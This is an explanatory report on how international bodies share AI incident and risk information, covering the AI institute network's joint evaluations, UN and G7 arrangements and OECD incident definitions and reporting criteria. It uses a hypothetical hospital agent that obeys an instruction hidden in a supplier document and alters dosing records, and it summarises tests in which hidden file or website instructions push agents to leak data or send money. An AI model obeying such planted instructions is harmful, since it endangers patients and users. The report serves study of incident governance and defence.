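# How international bodies share AI incident and risk information

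## What is shared, and why it has to cross borders

Information about AI incidents and risks is what companies, governments and researchers know about the harm that AI systems have done or could do. It includes accident reports, safety test results, and descriptions of weak points and the people who exploit them. Much of it is most useful outside the country where it arises. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed the rules of places without a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. They observed that most such models come from the United States and China, while the risks are global.

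A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. A company in one country trains a general-purpose model and runs it for customers from a data centre in a second country. A hospital in a third country connects the model to its pharmacy system as an agent, which means it carries out tasks on its own instead of only answering questions. A supplier's document arrives with an instruction hidden in the text. The agent follows the instruction and changes the dosing records, and eleven patients receive too much of a drug.

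The doctors see the patients and the incorrect records, but they cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model, the hospital's own set-up or the document. The data centre's operator sees ordinary traffic. The developer has logs of the model's inputs and outputs, but these do not show that anyone fell ill. The developer's country also has an AI institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models (many are called AI safety institutes or AI security institutes). Its staff tested the model before release and know that it sometimes follows instructions in hidden text, but they do not know that a hospital abroad relies on it for prescriptions.

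Real arrangements are a little less clear-cut. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, organisations that deploy a high-risk system keep the logs under their control and notify the provider of a serious incident before the authorities. So the hospital might also hold part of the technical record, and the first message to cross a border might be a customer's report to its supplier.

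That does not close the gap. The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, held a closed meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries in London in December 2025. According to its record of the meeting, *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), developers have technical knowledge that deployers lack, and deployers see effects that developers never see. Confidentiality clauses typically keep each from the other's data, so each can plausibly claim that the fault began elsewhere. The record does not present these points as a consensus of the participants. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view by running ten documented incidents, with variations, through a set of criteria for international escalation. They found a class of cases in which the developer observes the trigger but cannot see the harm. Examples include a model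 helping someone with a biological weapon and the theft of a model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model and let a thief run it.

These findings are less independent than they look, since Caio Machado of The Future Society co-wrote both the Gomez and the Schwab papers. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), by a separate team of Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, also concludes that no single actor can see every sign of harm. It cites a study of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. Those failures occurred inside the providers' own services, and an overdose in a foreign hospital is much further from any monitor. Some harm leaves no sign with a developer at all. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, mention state-run influence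 campaigns that came to light only through national intelligence work and investigative journalism.

The hospital's government can have the agent switched off at home, but it cannot repair the model. Schwab and colleagues describe governments in this position as having to govern models from companies they can neither license nor tax. Hospitals in other countries may be running the same model, because a developer can sell an identical one in every market and change only the paperwork. News of the overdoses therefore has to reach the developer and its government, and a warning has to reach everyone else who uses the model.

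Current rules do little to combine information from different actors. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, every reporting duty requires a single actor to report on what it controls, and no rule creates a body to put the reports together. If the hidden-text fault produced one odd case in each of ten countries, each country's authority could record its case as a local mishap.

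Many failures are local. If the hospital's contractor had merely given the agent the wrong permissions, only the hospital would need to fix the problem, and a worldwide warning would waste its recipients' time. The criteria of Gomez and colleagues therefore allow three outcomes: escalate, if containing the incident takes international coordination; alert, if other countries would benefit from knowing; and discard.

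### The kinds of information

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The eleven overdoses could count as one incident or eleven, and Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases as an open problem. An AI hazard is an event or condition involving an AI system that could plausibly lead to an incident. The hospital had a hazard from the day it allowed an agent that obeys hidden text to change doses. A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if chance or a late intervention had not prevented it, as when a nurse in another hospital notices an impossible dose and throws the syringe away. Official definitions of an incident, including the one used by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, tend to require actual harm, whereas some public databases also count near misses.

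Other information can exist before anything has gone wrong. An evaluation finding is the result of a test on a model, whoever ran it. For example, a test might find that the model obeyed hidden text in eight out of a hundred trials. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, which in this example is the model's failure to distinguish a document's contents from its user's instructions. A threat report describes who is exploiting or trying to exploit such a weakness, how they do it, and what traces they leave.

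Industry uses a similar list. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes what the Forum's members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) may share under a voluntary agreement they signed in March 2025. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Developers learn of these abilities largely through evaluations.

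Some kinds of information are safer to share than others. Once a hospital has removed patients' names, it can publish a description of an overdose without helping anyone repeat it. But an attacker can use a full account of a vulnerability until the developer has fixed it. Delay can also make information less useful, because models and the ways people deploy them change. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months, which leaves less time for a useful exchange than other industries have.

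### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum published its brief on May 12, 2026, because it thought people were using three terms interchangeably and designing poor systems as a result. The brief defines information sharing as the continuing exchange of findings, threats and lessons, not tied to any one event. Incident reporting is formally notifying a designated authority of a qualifying event. Incident response is containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it.

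| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight by an authority | Containment and repair |
| Timing | Continuing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Between all participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
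| Obligation | Voluntary | Usually a legal duty, sometimes voluntary | No general rule; the affected developer usually leads |

The practical argument behind the table concerns incentives. If telling peers about a weakness triggers a legal duty to report it, companies will tell them less, so the Frontier Model Forum advises lawmakers to keep peer sharing separate from mandatory reporting. It adds that a duty to report does not give the receiving authority the capacity to respond. For example, an office could receive a complete account of the overdoses but have no staff able to act on it.

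Both points are sensible, but the Forum has an interest, since its members are the companies that would have to report. In slides for a workshop of the US standards agency NIST two days later, the Frontier Model Forum noted that it takes no part in mandatory reporting. The dispute is over near misses and other early signs. The brief would leave most of these to voluntary sharing, on the ground that broad reporting duties bury authorities in reports of little value. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, writing for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, have argued for compulsory reporting of all incidents and near misses.

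The law so far is closer to the Forum's position. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report a near miss in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report four categories of incident, but three of them cover only incidents that cause actual harm, a limit that LawAI, a research institute for AI law, criticizes. A government would learn of a near miss like the nurse's discarded syringe only if somebody chose to report it. This is a serious weakness when a danger is new, because early signs are then most of the available evidence, and the company that holds them decides who hears about them.

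The brief's reporting channel also ends with the authority that receives the report. A warning about an event that one government sends to another, or to an international body, is a notification, and it needs its own rules on who may send it, on what evidence, and to whom.

### From the first sign to the response

Every arrangement for handling AI incidents has to get five things done, whichever bodies do them.

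1. Detect: developers, deployers, users, researchers and journalists notice that something is wrong, and now and then an intelligence agency does.
2. Report: the developer or the deployer sends a formal notice to a regulator or another designated authority.
3. Assess: regulators, AI institutes and outside investigators work out what happened, how bad it is and whether it could happen elsewhere.
4. Escalate: the national authority passes the incident to a higher or foreign authority because it meets set criteria, ideally through a focal point, the office in each country that sends and receives notifications at any hour.
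5. Respond: the developer repairs or withdraws the model, deployers stop using it, and governments warn the public or order a halt.

Gomez and colleagues found that criteria for escalation depend on two earlier layers, the data that somebody holds and the definitions that turn those data into a category of harm. A weakness in either layer carries through to the criteria. A threshold that depends on data nobody has will never trigger, however well it is worded. Thresholds are still commonly written before the data are available, perhaps because a threshold is easier to legislate than a flow of data.

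The hospital's country would probably get stuck at the assessment step. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what investigators need: the exact version of the model and of the system around it, documentation of both, a log of recent changes and, in severe cases, secure access to the system. The hospital knows the name of the product it bought but may not know that the developer updated the model the week before, and only the developer can supply the change log that would show this.

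Information also has to reach a body that can act on it. Most AI institutes have technical expertise but no enforcement powers. The Future Society explains that developers give the institutes early access to models voluntarily, and enforcement powers would put that relationship at risk. Regulators have these powers but often lack the expertise, and few formal channels connect them with the institutes. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the legal texts and likewise found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample had the power to act on their findings. In the hospital's case, the people best able to recognise the fault work in another country, for an office that cannot order the developer to fix it.

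### What holds information back

Suppose the hospital's government asks everyone to share what they know. The developer's lawyers decline to hand over logs that reveal how the product works. The AI institute cannot release its test results because its own government has classified them. The hospital's insurer advises the hospital to admit nothing. Nearly every account of why AI incident information isn't shared cites commercial secrecy, national security, and fear of liability or blame.

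Commercial secrecy exists among developers as well as in their contracts with deployers. Gekker and colleagues write that a few competing companies hold much of the knowledge that matters most for security and have few norms for sharing it, so a failure that one company discovers often stays unknown to the others until it happens again. This claim rests on expert judgement, not a count of cases, and the paper discloses a conflict of interest, since several of its authors work for firms that sell AI security services. Competition law also discourages sharing, because rivals worry that an antitrust authority will treat their exchanges about safety as collusion. Participants at the London meeting asked governments for explicit legal protection for such exchanges.

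National security limits what governments can share as much as what companies can. A threat report may rest on secret intelligence, and a rival state can learn what is now possible from a finding about a dangerous capability. Gekker and colleagues consider the balance between international openness and national security unresolved. They add that companies cannot conduct foreign relations, so any lasting international approach will need governments to deal with one another directly. Some incidents never enter the system. Schwab and colleagues note that South Korea's AI law exempts systems that serve only national defence or security, and the Council of Europe's convention on AI contains a similar reservation. When Gomez and colleagues applied their criteria to a case of military AI targeting, the outcome was "discard" because of such an exclusion, so they did not reach the question of how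 many people it had harmed.

Fear of liability or blame is the hardest of these to legislate away, since whoever reports an incident may be giving evidence to a future opponent in court. The London participants found no scheme that solved the problem by itself. Punishment discourages disclosure, a bare duty to report leads to filings that satisfy the rule but contain nothing useful, and voluntary schemes miss serious harm. India's 2025 AI guidelines plan a national incident database in which a report carries no penalty. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that had deliberately chosen to have no penalty. Of the 27 provisions on serious incident reporting that they examined, 19 state no consequence for a company that fails to report. Under such provisions, a company that expects lawsuits if it reports has an incentive to stay silent.

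## How international bodies divide the work

Suppose the hospital does report the overdoses, and its government wants to know whether the same fault is hurting patients elsewhere. Several international bodies work on AI risk, but governments set up most of them to improve test methods, review research or publish companies' descriptions of their own practices. Hardly any can receive reports of a specific incident, and even fewer can pass them on.

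### The network of AI institutes

The government might first try the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects AI institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, which builds many of the most capable models, is not a member, and the hospital's country probably isn't either.

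The members founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that they had renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 and that the United Kingdom had become its coordinator. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the coordinator's role runs through 2026. The new name leaves out "safety", and members now describe their shared work as the science of measuring and evaluating AI.

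Members contribute staff, test questions, software and knowledge of languages, and some also contribute computing power. The network makes its joint test reports and guidance public. Its first guidance document, completed around the time of a 2026 meeting in Seoul, is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models. It covers how to define a test's purpose, choose benchmarks, draw out a model's best performance and keep logs. Members plan to work on agents next.

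The network has no authority over developers, and membership does not guarantee an institute access to their models. In October 2026 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give Britain's institute new models before release, and had then reversed the request. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relayed the report and noted that neither the White House nor the companies had immediately commented. According to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*, the request had led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Both countries belong to the network, and Britain was coordinating it at the time. In its account of the San Diego meeting, the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026),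 promised to keep advocating for "U.S. interests" in the network as well as for rigorous measurement.

### The joint tests

The network's most substantial work is a series of joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) records what each of the ten institutes did in every published exercise. It covers three exercises up to October 2026, the last of them in July 2025.

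The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first test, a pilot in November 2024. They ran three benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The American institute handled a set of questions in 14 languages, and the model did substantially better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the pilot report from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, calls the exercise a "proof-of-concept". It says the network's other members gave "input" but does not name them.

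The second exercise, in February 2025, dealt mainly with language. The aim, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), was to find out whether test results change with the language of the test. Singapore and Japan led the language part, and Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity. Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, two models with downloadable weights, on more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. An AI model scored the answers, and human annotators checked the scores. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), contains separate analyses of nine languages, including Farsi, Malay and Telugu. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 percentage points, and the models sometimes gave part of a harmful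 instruction after a disclaimer.

The third exercise tested agents, and part of it resembles the hospital's problem. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to send out private data or money. A third group, used only to test for leaks, contained ordinary requests that an agent could easily mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them included a password.

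The institutes prepared 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. They also wrote simulated tools, so that an agent could appear to send money without sending any. Singapore ran the main tests on two unnamed models, a larger one with closed weights (Model A) and a smaller one with open weights (Model B). Two other models judged the test records, and people in the participating institutes then labelled the same records.

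An agent passed a harmful task only if it refused outright. It passed a task with a hidden instruction if the instruction had no effect, and it failed if it carried out any part of the instruction or refused the user's harmless request. Model A passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 percent across languages. Model B averaged about 23 percent, ranging from 14 to 35. The highest of these overall rates was below the lowest result for any category in the earlier conversational tests, although the two exercises used different models and questions.

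These figures include more than dangerous actions, because an agent could also fail by refusing harmless work or being unable to use its tools. About 30 percent of the harmless tasks in English failed in execution. The passes are also doubtful, because some agents copied a hidden instruction as if it were ordinary text and may have passed only because they never recognised it as an instruction. A more capable agent might have recognised it and obeyed. A high pass rate would therefore not have been very reassuring for the hospital. Seah and colleagues considered the test results less important than learning how to test agents.

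### Why laboratories disagree about the same model

If the developer's government tests the hospital's model and finds nothing wrong, while an institute abroad finds that it obeys hidden text, somebody has to work out which result to believe. In the cybersecurity part of the third exercise, the British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office all ran the same two open models, labelled E and F, on two collections of hacking puzzles, Cybench with 40 tasks and Intercode with 79. They started with a common set-up, and then each changed different settings. Seah and colleagues present the results by model and setting instead of by laboratory, so they explain what would make laboratories disagree but don't compare the laboratories' scores.

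One cause is the configuration, which includes temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15 on Intercode, Model E's average score fell by about 39 percent. Model F was much less sensitive, probably because two other settings already limited the randomness of its output. Two laboratories could therefore test Model E honestly but reach different conclusions about what it can do because they used different temperatures.

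Chance also affects the results. Model F had mixed results on 57 percent of the Intercode tasks, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and for Model E the share was 49 percent. If two laboratories each tried a task once, one could easily record a success and the other a failure. Uncertainty about the average score fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five attempts gave most of the benefit of ten. The fraud and leakage results, by contrast, come from a single run for each model and language.

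The test itself also had faults. One Intercode task told the agents to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task failed every time for both models, and in the case the testers examined, the agent could not download a file that an ordinary browser could reach. A keyword search found signs of such technical problems in 40 percent of Model F's failures and 13 percent of Model E's. These tasks could still be solved in other ways, so the search shows where scores may be too low but not by how much.

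Scoring is probably the most serious source of disagreement, since it affects what counts as unsafe. In the fraud and leakage tests, one AI judge disagreed with people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The judges were usually more lenient than people. In one case, they classified as harmless an order telling the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one. People also disagreed with one another, for example about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. When Korea's institute tested models of different sizes, the larger ones generally passed more often. However, one large model did worse than its smaller version on fraud, and the institute could not tell whether the model or the judge was responsible.

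In most categories, the AI judges disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In the second exercise, disagreement had been highest for Japanese, at 18.9 percent, and Telugu, at 15 percent, according to Adan and colleagues. A country whose language the AI judges handle badly has more reason than most to check foreign results itself.

Few countries can run such tests, even within the network. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the scoring tools. Australia ran its own tests in the second and third exercises, and France, Korea and the EU's AI Office did so in the third. No published record shows Kenya or Canada running tests in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on phishing, impersonation and other fraud for the third exercise, and its staff labelled the Kiswahili results, but Singapore ran the tasks and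 supplied the scoring method. Canada is a wealthy country, so money is not the whole explanation. The published records may omit some work, and they don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would also help with incidents, because an institute that has never run the tests must rely on another government's account of a hazard.

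### No procedure for incidents

All of this concerns test methods. The eight points of consensus published in February are about evaluations, and include setting a clear objective, making the work repeatable, including estimates of uncertainty and considering other languages. The guidance that followed covers the same ground in more detail. Neither of UK AISI's accounts of the network's work in 2026 describes an agreed way for members to tell each other about incidents, or specifies which events they should report, how quickly, or through which office.

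The members have come closest in discussing what evaluators should publish, a question they left open in February. Canada's institute later argued for being as open as possible about a test's aims and methods while withholding some details, such as data on chemical or biological weapons and techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. UK AISI lists the Canadian paper among the members' publications, so it is one institute's proposal and not a rule of the network. It could still be useful for incidents, since anyone writing a warning about the hospital's agent would also have to decide how much to say about the hidden text.

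Members follow up on each other's findings. After the third exercise showed that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them, the Singaporean and Korean institutes ran their own test. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) used 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival, to look for five kinds of leak. It appeared in June 2026, almost a year after the exercise. That is a reasonable pace for research, but the hospital's patients would need an answer in hours or days. The institutes' staff may well call one another when something goes wrong, but a government outside the network cannot rely on those calls and has no way of knowing whether they happen.

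### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has a wider membership than the network. In August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The General Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

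The Panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It writes one summary report a year for the Dialogue, and its co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year. The report may inform policy but not prescribe it, and military uses are outside the Panel's scope. The resolution gives the Panel no right to demand a company's logs or inspect a model. Because it relies on existing research, the Panel would learn of the overdoses only after somebody had investigated them and published the results, perhaps years later. It could then help governments see that hidden instructions were a general problem, but it could not provide an early warning.

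The Dialogue is a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026, alongside the UN's AI for Good summit, and the second for New York in 2027. Participants share their experience and views on policy, and the co-chairs summarise the discussion. The hospital's government would have a seat there, which it does not have in the institute network. But the Dialogue lasts at most two days a year and cannot bind anyone. A health minister who learned of the overdoses in August would have to wait until the following year to raise them there.

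### The Hiroshima reporting framework

A third arrangement collects information directly from developers. The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, began the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. One of the code's eleven actions is to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework through which companies describe how they follow the code. Twenty organisations took part in the first round.

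A company fills in a questionnaire about how it identifies risks, secures its systems, handles incidents and informs the public. The OECD publishes the answers, which the company can update each year. Taking part is voluntary, and the OECD does not audit the answers or penalise companies for poor ones.

The questions about incidents cover a company's procedures, not what happened, so the developer of the hospital's agent could truthfully describe a good system for receiving complaints without mentioning the overdoses. The answers still have some practical value, because a foreign regulator can find out whether a company claims to have an incident team and hold the company to that claim when the regulator needs help.

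### Which steps have an owner

Other bodies cover parts of the work. The OECD also runs a monitor that gathers news reports of AI incidents, and the International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence, much as the UN Panel does. The EU's AI Office receives incident reports from developers of the most capable models on the European market. The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. The table compares all of these with the five steps from detection to response.

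| Body | Detect | Report | Assess | Escalate | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Joint tests can reveal hazards | No | Common test methods; no mandate to investigate incidents | No published procedure | No |
| UN Scientific Panel | No | No | Yearly review of research | No | No |
| UN Global Dialogue | No | No | No | No | Policy discussion only |
| Hiroshima framework | No | Companies' procedures, not individual incidents | No | No | No |
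| OECD incident monitor | From news reports | No | Classifies published cases | No | No |
| International AI Safety Report | No | No | Review of research | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Through its own evaluations | Yes, for the most capable models on the EU market | Yes, for the same models | Within the EU | Can restrict or recall a model in the EU |
| US–China channel | No | No | No | Between two countries | No |

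The table shows a clear gap in escalation, because no body can take an incident from any country that reports one and pass it to all the others that need to know. Of the two entries that come closest, one serves the EU's member states and the other serves a single pair of governments. The hospital may be covered by neither.

Assessment is much less well covered than it looks, because most of the entries in that column are for bodies that review research or improve methods, which informs governments about risks in general. Outside the EU, none of these bodies has the job of investigating a single incident that involves several countries, or of comparing ten unusual cases from ten hospitals. Detection is also weak. The Future Society reports that experts at its London meeting thought incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits, and a monitor built on news reports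 misses any incident the news doesn't cover.

Incident reporting and response are largely national responsibilities, so gaps in them are not necessarily a failure of international bodies. These gaps still limit what international bodies could achieve, because countries without a working reporting system have little information to share. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries were for the risks of advanced AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

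### A central body or better links

On October 13, 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter calling for a new international organisation to fill the gap. According to *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), the news agency Report's summary of a Reuters story, the body would set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and keep a registry of significant security incidents. The signatories want the registry to become public eventually, and they consider voluntary commitments by companies inadequate. As proposed, the body would deal with hacking and escaped systems, so it might not cover other kinds of harm, such as the eleven drug overdoses.

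The best argument for a central body is that it can spot patterns that no two governments would notice. Linking 24 countries directly to one another would take 276 connections, and each office would still have to work out for itself that its one strange case matched cases elsewhere. With a common registry, each country needs only one connection, and someone is responsible for comparing the entries. A central body can also admit countries that will never have an AI institute, and it can depend less on the goodwill of any one government, which is a concern after the United States interrupted Britain's access to new models.

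Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh prefer to connect existing efforts. Their report, which the World Internet Conference published with contributions from many Chinese companies and institutes, calls for coordinated evaluations, incident reporting and joint responses. Each party's responsibilities would depend on what it controls, what information it can get and what it can do. This is the stronger part of the case for links, because a regulator can already order a hospital to switch off an agent and a developer can repair the model, whereas a new organisation could do neither until governments gave it the power. Willing governments can also start linking their efforts without the United States, which voted against a UN panel that only writes reports and so seems unlikely to soon accept a body that collects information about American companies' security failures.

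Some people also see no need for a new body because they think existing law is enough. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks of rogue AI systems. That may be true for the EU, which has an office that can receive reports and act on them, but it does not help a hospital outside the EU.

What governments will share depends on the kind of incident. They are unlikely to give a common registry details of a hacking technique that their own agencies might use, so direct links between a few trusted partners are probably the best available option for such cases. But the hospital's government would lose little by sharing an anonymous account of the overdoses, and would gain a lot from hearing about other cases. A registry for ordinary accidents would need no inspectors and perhaps no treaty, and an existing organisation could run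 it. The Future Society reports a similar proposal from the London meeting, for multilateral institutions to develop or encourage shared incident repositories. A repository helps people learn from past cases, but to warn other hospitals the same night, it would also need staff on duty and a contact in every participating country.

Britain may try to make progress on the question in the G20, a forum of large economies that it is due to lead. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, as LBC reported. Common standards would help governments agree on which incidents to warn about, but governments would still have to decide who sends the warnings.

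## Common definitions and reporting formats

A shared registry can only compare reports that count the same things. Suppose that in each of two countries, five hospitals have the dosing fault and eleven patients at each hospital receive an overdose. Nurses in each country catch a total of five other bad doses in time. One country's agency files 60 reports, one for each overdosed patient and each near miss. The other files five, one for each hospital where the fault hurt someone. The registry would show twelve times as many reports from the first country, although the two had identical accidents.

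Incident reports from different agencies are hard to match when they record different facts. For example, if one agency records the version of the AI model and another records only the hospital ward, nobody can tell that the same product failed in both places. Before agencies can pool their reports, they have to agree on what counts as an incident, where one incident ends and the next begins, and which facts every report should contain. The OECD has proposed a set of definitions and a list of facts to report, but it has largely left open how to count incidents.

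### The OECD definitions

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions of five terms, following a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. The definitions share four groups of harm: harm to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment.

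- An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to any of these harms, directly or indirectly.
- A serious AI incident leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment.
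- An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources.
- An AI hazard could plausibly lead to an AI incident.
- A serious AI hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster.

The definitions include deliberate misuse, faults that arise when two AI systems interact, and harm that happens before anyone uses a system, such as a breach of copyright during training. Psychological harm counts as harm to health.

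Perset and Aranda's definitions also leave several boundaries to each country, including when an incident becomes serious. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would treat an overdose that keeps a patient in hospital for an extra night as serious harm, but a country outside the EU could set a higher threshold. The definitions include the words "series of events" because small harms can add up to a serious incident, but they do not specify how many events or over what period. This wording also leaves unclear how to count incidents.

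Countries may also put the same harm in different categories. Election interference counts as a disruption of critical infrastructure in countries that classify elections as a critical function, and as harm to communities in other countries.

The hazard category is the loosest of the five. It includes near misses, so the nurse's discarded syringe has the same label as the fault that produced the bad dose. It also includes any risk that could plausibly lead to an incident, and the paper gives no test for plausibility.

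Some sources draw the line between incidents and hazards differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses "incident" for events that caused or could have caused harm. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are drafting a standard for incident reports that also counts near misses as incidents, according to *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, a set of slides by the standard's project editor, Garris. These differences would matter less if each report stated separately whether any harm occurred, because a registry could then sort reports by whichever definition it preferred.

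### The 29 criteria

The OECD published its format in February 2025 in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). The paper started with 88 possible criteria from four sources: an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, the OECD's portal for product recalls, its monitor of AI incidents in the news, and the independent AI Incident Database. It kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that supplied other important details. Seven of the resulting 29 criteria are mandatory.

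| Group | Mandatory | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata (9) | Title; description; how the AI system relates to the incident; who is submitting the report; supporting material | Date of first known occurrence; country; name and version of the system; developer or deployer |
| Harm details (4) | Severity; type of harm | Amount of harm; whether someone used the system in an unintended or wrongful way |
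| People and planet (3) | None | Who was affected; effects on human rights; relevant AI principles |
| Economic context (4) | None | Industry; business function; link to critical infrastructure; how widely the system is deployed |
| Data and input (1) | None | Role of the training data |
| AI model (3) | None | Role of the model; usage rights; interaction between several AI systems |
| Task and output (2) | None | The system's task; its highest level of autonomy |
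| Other information (3) | None | Action taken; steps to reproduce the incident; anything else |

Many of the answers are tick-boxes or choices from a list, which makes reports easier to compare. For severity, the person reporting chooses one of the five defined terms or writes in another. For the AI system's relationship to the incident, they can choose more than one of six main options: direct cause, contributing factor, failure of the system to act when it should have, overreliance or intentional misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. The hospital could tick "direct cause" because the agent changed the doses, "intentional misuse" because someone hid an instruction in a document, and "human error" if its contractor had given the agent too much access.

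The format complements national reporting rules without replacing them, and each country decides how to respond to a report. An authority can make more of the criteria mandatory or ask for further details from companies with privileged access to the system. Perset and colleagues specify what data a report contains but leave the design of the form to whoever collects the data.

The mandatory criteria make it easy for anyone to submit a report, including a patient or a journalist. That is sensible for a public system, because a patient may not know which model a hospital uses. But the date, country and system name are optional, and an agency would need these most to connect a report with one from abroad. Ten hospitals in ten countries could each submit a valid report of an overdose without naming the product.

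### One incident, field by field

The following case shows how much of the form an agency can complete at the start. A record in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, dated December 1, 2026, describes a breach of Canadian government networks. According to its AI-written summary, attackers using AI-assisted tools affected 4,600 people and organisations and compromised 125,000 documents. The breach reached the export control system, and some public services shut down temporarily. Neither the AI system nor its developer is identified in the record.

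The table shows what a Canadian official could probably have entered on the OECD's form on the day the government discovered the breach, and who could have supplied the rest.

| Criterion | Day one | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Title, description and supporting material (mandatory) | A brief account of the intrusion and the shutdowns | Investigators add detail |
| Relationship to the AI system (mandatory) | Intentional misuse, if there are already signs of AI tools | The developer's logs could confirm what the AI did |
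| Severity (mandatory) | Incident | Investigators decide whether it was serious |
| Type of harm (mandatory) | Public interest or critical infrastructure | Investigators add harm to rights if personal data leaked |
| Date and country | Canada, and the date of discovery | The government's own network logs may show an earlier start |
| Amount of harm | Probably unknown | Investigators count the documents and people |
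| Name, version and developer of the system | Probably unknown | Traces of the attack may suggest a name, and the developer can confirm it |
| Role of the model, level of autonomy, steps to reproduce | Unknown | Mostly the developer |

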